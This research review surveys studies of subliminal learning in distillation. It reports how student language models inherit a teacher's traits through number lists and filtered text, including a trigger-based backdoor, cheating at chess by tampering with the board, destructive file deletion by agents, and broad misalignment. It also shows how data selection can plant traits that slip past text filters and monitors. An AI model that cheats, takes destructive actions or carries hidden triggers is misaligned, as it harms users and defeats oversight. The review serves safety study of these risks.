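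The student had therefore learned something about the function, but it is uncertain how much. With two other random networks, students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula. The result also depended on training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote scored 0.00. The format of the answers evidently passes to the student more easily than the function, since even this student always answered with four whole numbers, which the original model did in only 0.1% of cases.

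Students can also acquire a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Dubiński's team trained teachers based on Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if a prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. After learning from about 90,000 number lists, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on prompts with male names or no name. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students, but never exceeded 1% when LoRA could change all layers at the same rank.

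These students also matched the teacher's probabilities. A student that learned from the written numbers alone needed 4.5 million lists, and at the end of training it answered in French on 8.5% of the trigger prompts.

The last experiment tested whether students inherit cheating. In the chess task ctfish, a model plays against an engine that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position of the pieces. The researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B until it tried to cheat in nearly every game, then had it write 100,000 number lists. Students trained to match its probabilities on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't by itself cause cheating. Each student played only 64 games, but all three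 students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in at least half of theirs.

In the perfect-labels experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the traces included discussion of passing the tests, so students could have picked up reward hacking from the wording. That explanation doesn't apply to Dubiński's data, which were lists of numbers.

### How much of the teacher's behaviour arrives?

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared students trained on cautious teachers' answers with students trained on permissive teachers' answers to the same harmless prompts. The studies of refusal in reasoning models lack this comparison, but the answers used here did not include reasoning traces.

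To make a teacher permissive, the researchers found the direction in its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and subtracted it with increasing strength. Teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and each student learned from one teacher's answers. If $t_\alpha$ is the share of harmful requests that a teacher fulfils at strength $\alpha$, and $s_\alpha$ is the share that its student fulfils, the transfer ratio is

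$$\tau(\alpha) = \frac{s_\alpha - s_0}{t_\alpha - t_0},$$

where $t_0$ and $s_0$ belong to the unaltered teacher and its student. Subtracting $s_0$ removes the effect of fine-tuning in general. For Qwen2.5-7B at the greatest strength, the ratio is $(60 - 6)/(92 - 4) = 0.61$.

| Strength of the change | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
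|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed almost as safe as before until its teacher was fulfilling nearly all harmful requests. Qwen's students became less safe at much lower strengths. At strength 0.15, the Llama teacher fulfilled 45% of harmful requests while its student fulfilled 5%, so a developer can't conclude that a teacher is safe because its student is.

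These ratios may partly reflect visible signs of the trait in the teacher's answers. Vo and colleagues observe that König's team removed garbled answers but not those that showed signs of the trait, so a permissive teacher's answers could have sounded more compliant. The test also used only 100 harmful requests, and König and colleagues didn't check whether subtracting a random direction would have a similar effect.

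Recorded plans for software agents are closer to working traces. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "clean". On average, this left 145 plans, about 1,600 words in all.

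Given unclear tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the biased teacher's students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of that increase came from the terse format of the plans, because training on them leads a model to commit to an action at once. Students of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a more realistic test, where models could investigate first and the software carried out their commands, the biased teacher's students destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the comparison student and 6.4% for the original model.

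The 35.5% is an average of three training runs, which gave 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%, so a single run is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the behavior. This doesn't contradict the French backdoor result, because their teacher had learned its rule less thoroughly and its students were trained on far less data.

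### Does the teacher or the text decide?

When a student learns by supervised fine-tuning, the teacher influences it only through the text the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues also used training methods in which the teacher scores text that another model wrote, so they could separate the teacher's influence from that of its text.

The researchers first combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising one). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on about 4,100 harmful answers. For instance, a model trained on medical advice learned to tell users who felt better that they could simply stop taking an antidepressant. Another language model scored answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence,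 a threshold that excluded nonsense. This judge agreed with a human on 88% to 96% of answers, depending on the task.

Misalignment spread well beyond the combination of task and domain a model had trained on. It spread more readily to the same task in another domain than to another task in the same domain, and advice and tutoring strongly affected each other. Harmful training on medical advice therefore tends to affect a model's financial advice more than its summaries of medical texts. A small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences showed the same pattern. In that model, misalignment spread further from tasks it had learned well than from tasks that were hard for it.

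The misaligned models then became teachers. Their students started from the original aligned model and practised on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. For supervised fine-tuning and for matching the teacher's probabilities, the teacher wrote the answers, and the researchers removed those with low scores for alignment or coherence. On-policy students wrote their own answers. These are the average shares of misaligned answers over all 12 combinations:

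| Model | Teachers | Supervised fine-tuning | Matching probabilities | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

On-policy students became more misaligned than those that imitated the teacher's text, even though they never trained on anything the teacher had written. One possible reason is that they occasionally wrote harmful answers and the teacher's scores encouraged them. Askin and colleagues tested this by removing such answers before each training step, which left 80–85% of the data. The filtering made almost no difference. The rate of misaligned answers was 39.6% with filtering and 39.3% without it for Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo.

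The on-policy loss may explain how harmless text could have this effect. Suppose a student writes "ask your doctor first" and assigns "first" a probability of 0.8, while the misaligned teacher assigns it 0.1. The penalty at that token is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.1 = 2.08$, so training makes the cautious word less likely, even though filtering the answer's text would turn up only good advice.

A single score for a whole answer may be enough to pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers, and a judge with a hidden trait gave each answer one score. The students picked up the trait although they saw no text from the judge.

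Askin and colleagues next kept the teacher and changed the text. In one test, students matched the probabilities of a Qwen3-14B teacher on answers written either by that teacher or by a model with a different misalignment. The last four columns give the share of misaligned answers on four kinds of question:

| Teacher misaligned on | Writer of the text misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
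|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

The pattern depended heavily on the teacher and hardly at all on the writer. An aligned teacher could even realign a misaligned student using harmful text. Llama students that had given misaligned answers 75.3% of the time did so only 3.3% of the time after learning to match an aligned teacher's probabilities on the same kind of advice that had made them misaligned.

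When a student is trained to match its teacher, the text only determines the positions at which the two are compared. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to imitate the text itself, so training on harmful text is still harmful.

The training text does affect how much of the trait passes to the student. For Llama, Askin and colleagues compared the broad prompts with MATH, a collection of competition problems. The teachers in this comparison gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

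| Training method | Students trained on broad prompts | Students trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The mathematics students saw over six times as many different answers but acquired much less of the trait. The broad prompts included questions about health, money and sport, and an answer that passes a filter at 60 out of 100 can still lean slightly towards bad advice. The higher figures may therefore be partly due to visible content.

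The mathematics figures have a different problem, because no student learned mathematics from an aligned teacher and the comparison is with the original model. Yan and colleagues found that ordinary training on mathematics can weaken safety by itself, so some of the rise from 6.7% to 25.6% may not come from the teacher's misalignment. The same doubt applies to the 21.8% reached by students that matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the dataset's own reference answers.

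### From number lists to reasoning traces

Very little of this evidence comes from reasoning traces. Cloud and colleagues did train students on them, but the later experiments used other kinds of data. Students learned the backdoor and the chess cheating from numbers, the random function mainly from word lists, and letter counting from ordinary answers. König's and Askin's students also learned from ordinary answers, mostly limited to 256 tokens, and Dang's from plans of about a dozen words. All of these are far shorter than DeepSeek's reasoning traces. Askin's answers to MATH problems, at up to 1,024 tokens, come closest, but the models that wrote them were not reasoning models.

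Numbers are useful to researchers because a list of them can't contain an argument for owls or an excuse for cheating, so any transfer must depend on patterns that a reader would not recognise. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) add in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that numbers gave the strongest effect in the original experiments. They also found the effect with code and paraphrased text. The original experiments found that reasoning traces can pass on a trait too, which is unsurprising given how many other kinds of data can.

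The size of the effect is much harder to generalize. In Askin's experiments, switching from broad prompts to mathematics cut the rise in misalignment after supervised fine-tuning by more than 60%, with the same teachers and student model. A reasoning trace resembles both kinds of text. Its calculations leave the teacher little choice of wording, but it also contains thousands of tokens of planning, doubt and commentary, which a teacher's trait could affect. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the larger and more varied datasets used in commercial training could strengthen transfer, but they haven't tested this.

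Traces also make it difficult to prove that a trait went unmentioned. A simple rule can confirm that a list contains only digits and commas, but a 6,000-token trace may contain hints of a preference that both a keyword filter and a judge miss. Comparing students trained on traces from teachers with and without a planted trait would still show how much passes in total, even if it couldn't fully separate the effect of hidden patterns from that of faint hints.

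Most of these results also depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Nemotron-3-Nano, a student from another model family, learned almost nothing about counting from the answers that had improved Qwen. DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students are therefore less exposed to this kind of transfer than their heavy use of DeepSeek-R1's traces might suggest. The risk is greater when a developer distils one model into related models. NVIDIA did this with Nemotron 3 Ultra through on-policy distillation, and Askin's filter on the visible text made almost no difference with that method.

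## How does an unmentioned trait pass, and when does it fail to?

Cloud and colleagues offered a short mathematical argument for why subliminal learning works best when teacher and student share a base model. The argument applies to number lists, code and reasoning traces.

### The argument from a shared starting point

Suppose both models start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and training has then moved the teacher by a small step $d$. Let $f_\theta$ be a model's outputs on the carrier data, such as its scores for every possible next token. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each weight, so the teacher's outputs are roughly $f_{\theta_0} + Jd$. The student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

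$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_\theta - f_{\theta_0 + d}\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla L(\theta_0) \approx -J^\top J d.$$

With a learning rate of $\eta$, the student therefore moves by $\Delta = \eta J^\top J d$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's own step is

$$d \cdot \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. If the teacher's step was a gradient step towards a trait, such as liking owls, the student's step strengthens that trait too, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

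A toy model with two weights shows how little this guarantees. Suppose its only output on the carrier data is $w_1 + 2w_2$, so that $J = (1, 2)$, and the teacher has raised $w_1$ by 0.1 and left $w_2$ unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student raises $w_1$ by 0.01 and $w_2$ by 0.02. It has moved slightly towards the teacher in $w_1$, but twice as far in $w_2$, which the teacher didn't change.

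The size of the effect depends on $Jd$, the resulting change in the teacher's outputs on the carrier data. When $Jd$ is small, the student barely moves. The argument also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. A student with different starting weights has its own Jacobian $J_1$, so the teacher's change contributes $\eta (J_1 d)\cdot(Jd)$ to the inner product, and this term can be positive or negative.

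Real training takes many steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at $\theta_0$. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied this multi-step case in a small image classifier. The network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher had, saw only images of noise, and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

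At 78% of training steps, the update that imitated the teacher also improved digit recognition. The direction of imitation was almost perpendicular to the direction that improved recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, so the effect was tiny but persistent. When the researchers removed the component that improved recognition from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. The drop is unsurprising, since they removed the part that helped, but the result shows that the student could imitate the teacher just as well without acquiring the skill.

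Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured how much of a teacher's change is visible to the student. If $g$ is the direction in the weights that strengthens the trait, they compute

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{pub}} = J^\top (JJ^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} J d, \qquad \chi = \frac{g \cdot \Delta\theta_{\text{pub}}}{g \cdot d},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. $\Delta\theta_{\text{pub}}$ is the part of the teacher's movement that a student could reconstruct from the outputs it sees, and $\chi$ is the share of the trait in that part.

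The models first learned to classify both digits and pictures of clothing. The teacher then learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student matched the teacher's outputs on digits only. In two convolutional networks, $\chi$ was about zero and the confusion didn't pass. In a narrow fully connected network, $\chi$ was 0.11 and the student showed about 41% of the teacher's confusion. Wider networks of the same type passed on less. In a quantum neural network, $\chi$ was 0.73 and the student showed 95% of the confusion. So a shared start isn't enough if the relevant change doesn't show up in the carrier data. These results are only a loose guide to how much a language model would pass on, because these networks had separate outputs for digits and clothing, whereas a language model uses one vocabulary for every subject.

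### Which numbers carry the trait?

Schrodi and colleagues looked in the number lists for the parts of the data that matter, which the argument above doesn't identify. After "412, 533", for example, an owl-loving teacher might write 654 and a cat-loving one 655. Schrodi's team calls a point where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens a divergence token. These tokens are rare, but when the team left them out of the training loss, the effect disappeared, according to Nief and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes it as mostly gone.

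A single divergence token can't identify a trait. The 654 might distinguish a teacher that prefers owls from one that prefers cats, but not from one that prefers eagles. Only the teacher's actual preference fits all the divergence tokens, so a student trained on many different ones should be more likely to learn the preference for owls.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed a more specific link between numbers and animals in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens in a space of only a few thousand dimensions, so some unrelated tokens share directions, and raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. The paper calls these tokens entangled. Telling a teacher to love owls raises the probability of "owl", which slightly raises the probability of "087", so "087" appears a little more often in the teacher's lists. A student that learns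 to write "087" more often then also becomes more likely to say "owl".

The link can be tested without training. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, and it tended to succeed and fail with the same animals as subliminal learning. For most animals, the numbers entangled with the animal also appeared more often in the matching teacher's lists. In GPT-4.1 nano, preventing the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5% cut the rate of successful transfer from 60% to about 28%.

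Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens, and students still acquired the trait. Blank's team also points out that a cat-loving student never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal. If training had simply made the word "cat" more probable, the word should appear in those answers too.

It's also unclear how much depends on the numbers themselves and how much on their order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws from those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the sequence. In three versions of Pythia-160M, a small research model, students trained on these lists acquired 40–92% as much of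 the preference as students of the biased teacher. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, the figure was 5–36%. In earlier experiments on larger models trained to follow instructions, shuffling a teacher's numbers nearly eliminated the effect. So simple frequencies seem to carry the signal in some models, and longer patterns in others.

### A direction in the student's activations

Blank and colleagues explain how the trait gets from the numbers into the student. When a model reads "You love cats" before a request for numbers, its internal activations shift. If $h(s, x)$ is the model's activation for system prompt $s$ and request $x$, the average shift is

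$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

This shift, used as a steering vector, makes a model behave as if it had read the prompt when it hasn't. Training on the teacher's lists also shifts the student's activations, and $v_{\text{student}}$ is the average of that shift. The two vectors became closely aligned as training went on, but for students of an unbiased teacher the alignment stayed at about 0.1.

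The earlier calculation helps explain why. In the owl experiment, the teacher and student have the same weights and only the teacher's prompt differs, so there is no weight change $d$. If the prompt adds $v$ to the activations, and $K$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the activations, then imitating the teacher pushes the student's activations in the direction $K^\top K v$. The inner product of this direction with $v$ is again a squared length. Blank's team found that real gradients contain a small, consistent component along $v_{\text{teacher}}$.

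They then added or removed these vectors to see whether they cause the transfer:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the prompted teacher writes its lists | The student acquires almost none of the preference |
| Add $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to a teacher without the prompt | The student acquires the preference |
| Add $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model, without training it | The model shows the preference |
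| Undo the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ in a trained student | More than half of the preference disappears |

This account also explains why preferences for some animals don't transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between how well the steering vector worked in the original model and how strongly the student acquired the preference was 0.75. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. In another experiment, students of a teacher steered with a random vector learned the vector, but it didn't correspond to any trait, so nothing noticeable changed. The student may always learn the teacher's vector, even when it produces no trait that a test can detect.

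*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* supports this view over entanglement. It compares several measures with the preferences that Qwen2.5 students acquired in twelve settings. The effect of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with those preferences at 0.35 to 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for the two measures based on entangled tokens.

Other results don't fit as well. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students of a steered teacher imitate its steering vector but students of a prompted teacher do not, which contradicts Blank's main finding. In Tang's experiments with Pythia, steering predicted transfer, but not after the researchers accounted for how strongly the teacher held its preference. Dubiński and colleagues found a steering vector that predicted the random network about as well as their student did, but none of their vectors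 matched the best student at counting letters. A single direction seems enough for a favourite animal, but probably not for every skill.

The link between the direction and the numbers may be largely accidental. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama, although the noise hardly changed the models' own preferences. The noise should have weakened transfer if transfer depended on meaningful connections. Accidental connections would differ between models, which is one more reason for a shared base model to matter.

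### Many weak correlations

A fourth explanation ignores what happens inside the model and looks only at its probabilities. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the observation that the log-probability of a response $r$ to a request $p$ under system prompt $s$ is approximately an inner product of two vectors:

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle.$$

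The vector $\phi(s)$ represents the prompt and $\psi(p, r)$ represents the training example. Each has around 10,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible texts. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) found this low-rank structure in real models.

The effect of adding an owl prompt is then the same direction, $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, for every example, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. An example points towards owls if

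$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing), \psi(p, r) \rangle > 0.$$

When the owl-loving teacher writes the responses, the average of the left-hand side is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. A list of numbers from this teacher therefore points towards owls on average, if only slightly. Suppose each list pushes the student towards owls by 0.05 units on average, with random variation of 1 unit. After 100 lists, the total push is 5 units and the random variation is 10, so the variation hides the preference. After 10,000 lists, the push is 500 units, five times the variation of 100.

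If this is right, data can pass on a trait without a biased teacher having written it. Aden-Ali's team took an ordinary dataset in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer, and selected the pairs for which a chosen system prompt most strengthened the model's leaning towards the preferred answer. They removed examples directly related to the target behaviour, then trained models on the rest without the prompt. Some of the resulting models had a favourite animal, some took on the persona of an evil ruler, and some answered in a foreign language although all the data were in English. Hu and colleagues confirmed that selecting data this way strengthens the intended trait more than selecting at random from the same dataset.

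In lecture notes on this work, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) state the key assumption that the vectors $\psi(p, r)$ are roughly the same in different models. Examples chosen with one model should then also affect another, and with selected preference data they do. But if the assumption held equally well for number lists, the owl experiment should also work between unrelated models, and it usually doesn't. The theory convincingly explains why weak signals add up, but it doesn't yet predict which of them two models will share.

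### An artefact of LoRA?

Some researchers doubt that subliminal learning matters much outside the laboratory, because so many of the early experiments used LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that the effect in Qwen2.5-7B followed an inverted U as the LoRA rank rose. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, weakened on either side, and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% for the original model:

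| Prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen's default | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen's default | ChatGPT's | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 85.6 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT's | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
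| None | None | 13.1 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 14.7 | 11.4 |

At rank 32, changing the prompt reduced wolf answers from 50.4% to 12.9% or 19.9%, depending on the new prompt. Even the 19.9%, which came from the ChatGPT prompt, may just be how Qwen answers under that prompt rather than a remnant of the trait. Students trained with no system prompt mentioned wolves about equally often under it, and the figure hardly changed with rank.

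The effect depends on particular tokens in the prompt. Nief's team recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and found little effect when they applied them everywhere except at that word. Students trained without a system prompt sometimes acquired the trait too, but in those cases the effect was located at the formatting tokens that surround every message. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context.

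Blank's team also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, but they interpret the result differently. They argue that low-rank training makes it easy for a student to learn a single steering vector, and that full fine-tuning can teach the vector too, but too weakly for the preference to show. Nief and colleagues' results are also consistent with the student learning a steering vector, since the strongest single direction in the LoRA weights reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64.

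The inverted U that both papers set out to explain disappeared in later experiments. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) notes that earlier researchers had used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need higher ones. With 10,000 number lists and a suitable learning rate for each rank, low-rank students acquired the preference, which removed the left side of the curve. With 250,000 lists, the right side disappeared too, and students acquired the trait at every LoRA rank. Fully fine-tuned students approached the same level as their data grew to a million lists.

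The additional lists had to be different from the earlier ones. Students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 lists acquired less of the trait than students trained twice on 25,800 lists. This fits the idea of divergence tokens, because repeating a list adds no new divergence tokens. Feng also found that the probability of "cat" in a fully fine-tuned student rose smoothly for a thousand steps before the student first named a cat. An experiment that only counts answers could easily miss a trait at that stage.

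Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably protect a student. The amounts of data aren't unusual, since DeepSeek's collection was a similar size. Blank's team also found that the effect depends on optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate.

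Neither account explains why low ranks need so much less data, or what Feng found with preference data selected by Aden-Ali's method. Transfer there became stronger with rank when students wrote short stories or answered everyday questions, but not when they named a favourite animal in one word. Nief's wolf figures are also puzzling. Students trained under the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in at most 1% of answers under Qwen's own prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A trait that simply failed to activate wouldn't lower the rate, so something in the training suppressed the answer. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes the whole effect as "very brittle" and notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on.

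### Transfer between different models

Blank and colleagues tested why number lists rarely pass a trait between unrelated models. Steering a Qwen model towards an animal made it better at predicting the lists of a Qwen teacher that preferred that animal, but steering an OLMo model towards the same animal made it worse. The student can learn the preference from the numbers only if its vector for the animal affects numbers in the same way as the teacher's.

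Ordinary text offers different models more common ground. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post from the AI safety research programme LASR Labs, researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to answer everyday questions briefly while infusing its answers with love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that matched any of about a hundred patterns for the topic. They then told GPT-5-mini what the target was and how Gemma was trying to promote it, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer with even one rating above zero.

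Students based on Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Gemma 3 4B still began to name the target as their favourite leader, place or religion, about as readily as students that shared the teacher's base model. Students trained on neutral answers did not.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether this is the same phenomenon. The pro-New York answers recommended expanding public transport as a response to climate change, and the pro-Stalin ones often used the phrase "forging ahead". Connections like these exist in the world, so any model could have learned them, whereas the link between owls and 087 may exist only inside one model. One commenter had Claude Opus 4.5 read a sample of each dataset with the topic's name hidden, and it identified New York, Stalin and the United Kingdom but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers replied that many weak effects add up in both cases. This matters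 because a monitor built on a different model could learn to detect connections that exist in the world but might never detect those that exist only inside the original model.

Tang and colleagues went back to number lists and changed one part of the shared history at a time. They used research models that differ in their random starting weights, in the order or source of their training text, in size, or in design. Each student learned from the lists of a teacher with a favourite animal. The table gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control student, and the median gain among those students alone:

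| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
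| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some preference passed in every case, so a shared starting point makes transfer much easier but isn't necessary. This is consistent with the mathematical argument, which shows only that a shared start is enough to push the student in the right direction. In OLMo, training on the same text helped at least as much as sharing starting weights, which suggests that models trained on similar text can acquire similar accidental links. But the gains between different models were mostly small. In Pythia, the largest often came after the student had trained on numbers for so long that its general command of language had suffered.

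Traits passed between different models more easily through on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 pairs, the other model was a better teacher than a biased copy of the student's own base model. But this method trains the student on the teacher's probability for "bear", even when the text never mentions one. When the researchers matched the student to the teacher on only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, leaving out animal names, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. A small part still passed when the teacher and student were the same model. So anyone who checked the probabilities as well as the text could have seen most of what the smaller model passed to the larger one.

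The ability to pass on a trait turned out to be separate from the ability to acquire one. Pythia-160M passed the preference on to every larger Pythia model with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Early in pretraining, a model could pass on the preference by step 2,000 but couldn't acquire it until about step 4,000. A developer who finds that a model doesn't pass a trait on to a copy of itself therefore can't conclude that the model's data are harmless to other models.

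### From numbers to pictures

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* tested whether a preference learned from numbers also affects how a model handles images. The students, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both text and images, each trained on 100,000 number lists. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards those of pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between pictures of other things and pictures of the favourite, compared with 0.8% after only 10,000 lists.

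The same kind of model supplies the text input for an image generator, Qwen-Image. When a cat student filled that role, the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often when asked for "My favorite cute creature." Students of teachers with a favourite colour or art style barely changed the pictures. The researchers suggest that training adds roughly the same vector everywhere, as Blank's account predicts. In the generator, the whole prompt influences which animal appears, so a small shift everywhere has an effect, whereas the colour of a dress depends mainly on the single word "dress".

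These experiments also help to settle whether a student of an owl-loving teacher comes to like owls or only has a more active concept of them. Students of teachers told to hate cats also drew more cats, though fewer than students of cat-loving teachers did. In text, the students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. But students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, while students of teachers that hated it did so in only 3%. A student can therefore learn the teacher's attitude from number lists, but sometimes it picks up only the topic.

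### When the student misses the target

The two-weight example showed that imitation can move a student in directions in which its teacher never moved. Something similar happens with real traits. To measure it, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* records how much each possible answer $z'$ gains when the teacher's trait is $z$:

$$\mathrm{SL}(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)},$$

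averaged over questions $q$ such as "What's your favorite color?" If a student's probability of "green" rises from 5% to 20%, that is a gain of 1.39. A rise in "emerald" from 1% to 3% is a gain of 1.10. A teacher that loved emerald did in fact raise green more than emerald.

The researchers trained students of 900 teachers, with 30 possible traits in each comparison. In 75.3% of cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's trait, and in 56.4% that answer came from the same group, such as the same family of colours. If the gains were random, one of the 29 other answers would come out ahead in 97% of cases. The teacher's trait therefore has an advantage over the others, but closely related traits share much of it.

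The pattern appeared with several kinds of carrier data, including Python code and worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which are the closest of these to reasoning traces. Early in training, a group of related traits tends to rise together, and the teacher's own trait separates from the others later. Adding an opposing trait to the teacher's data seems to sharpen this separation.

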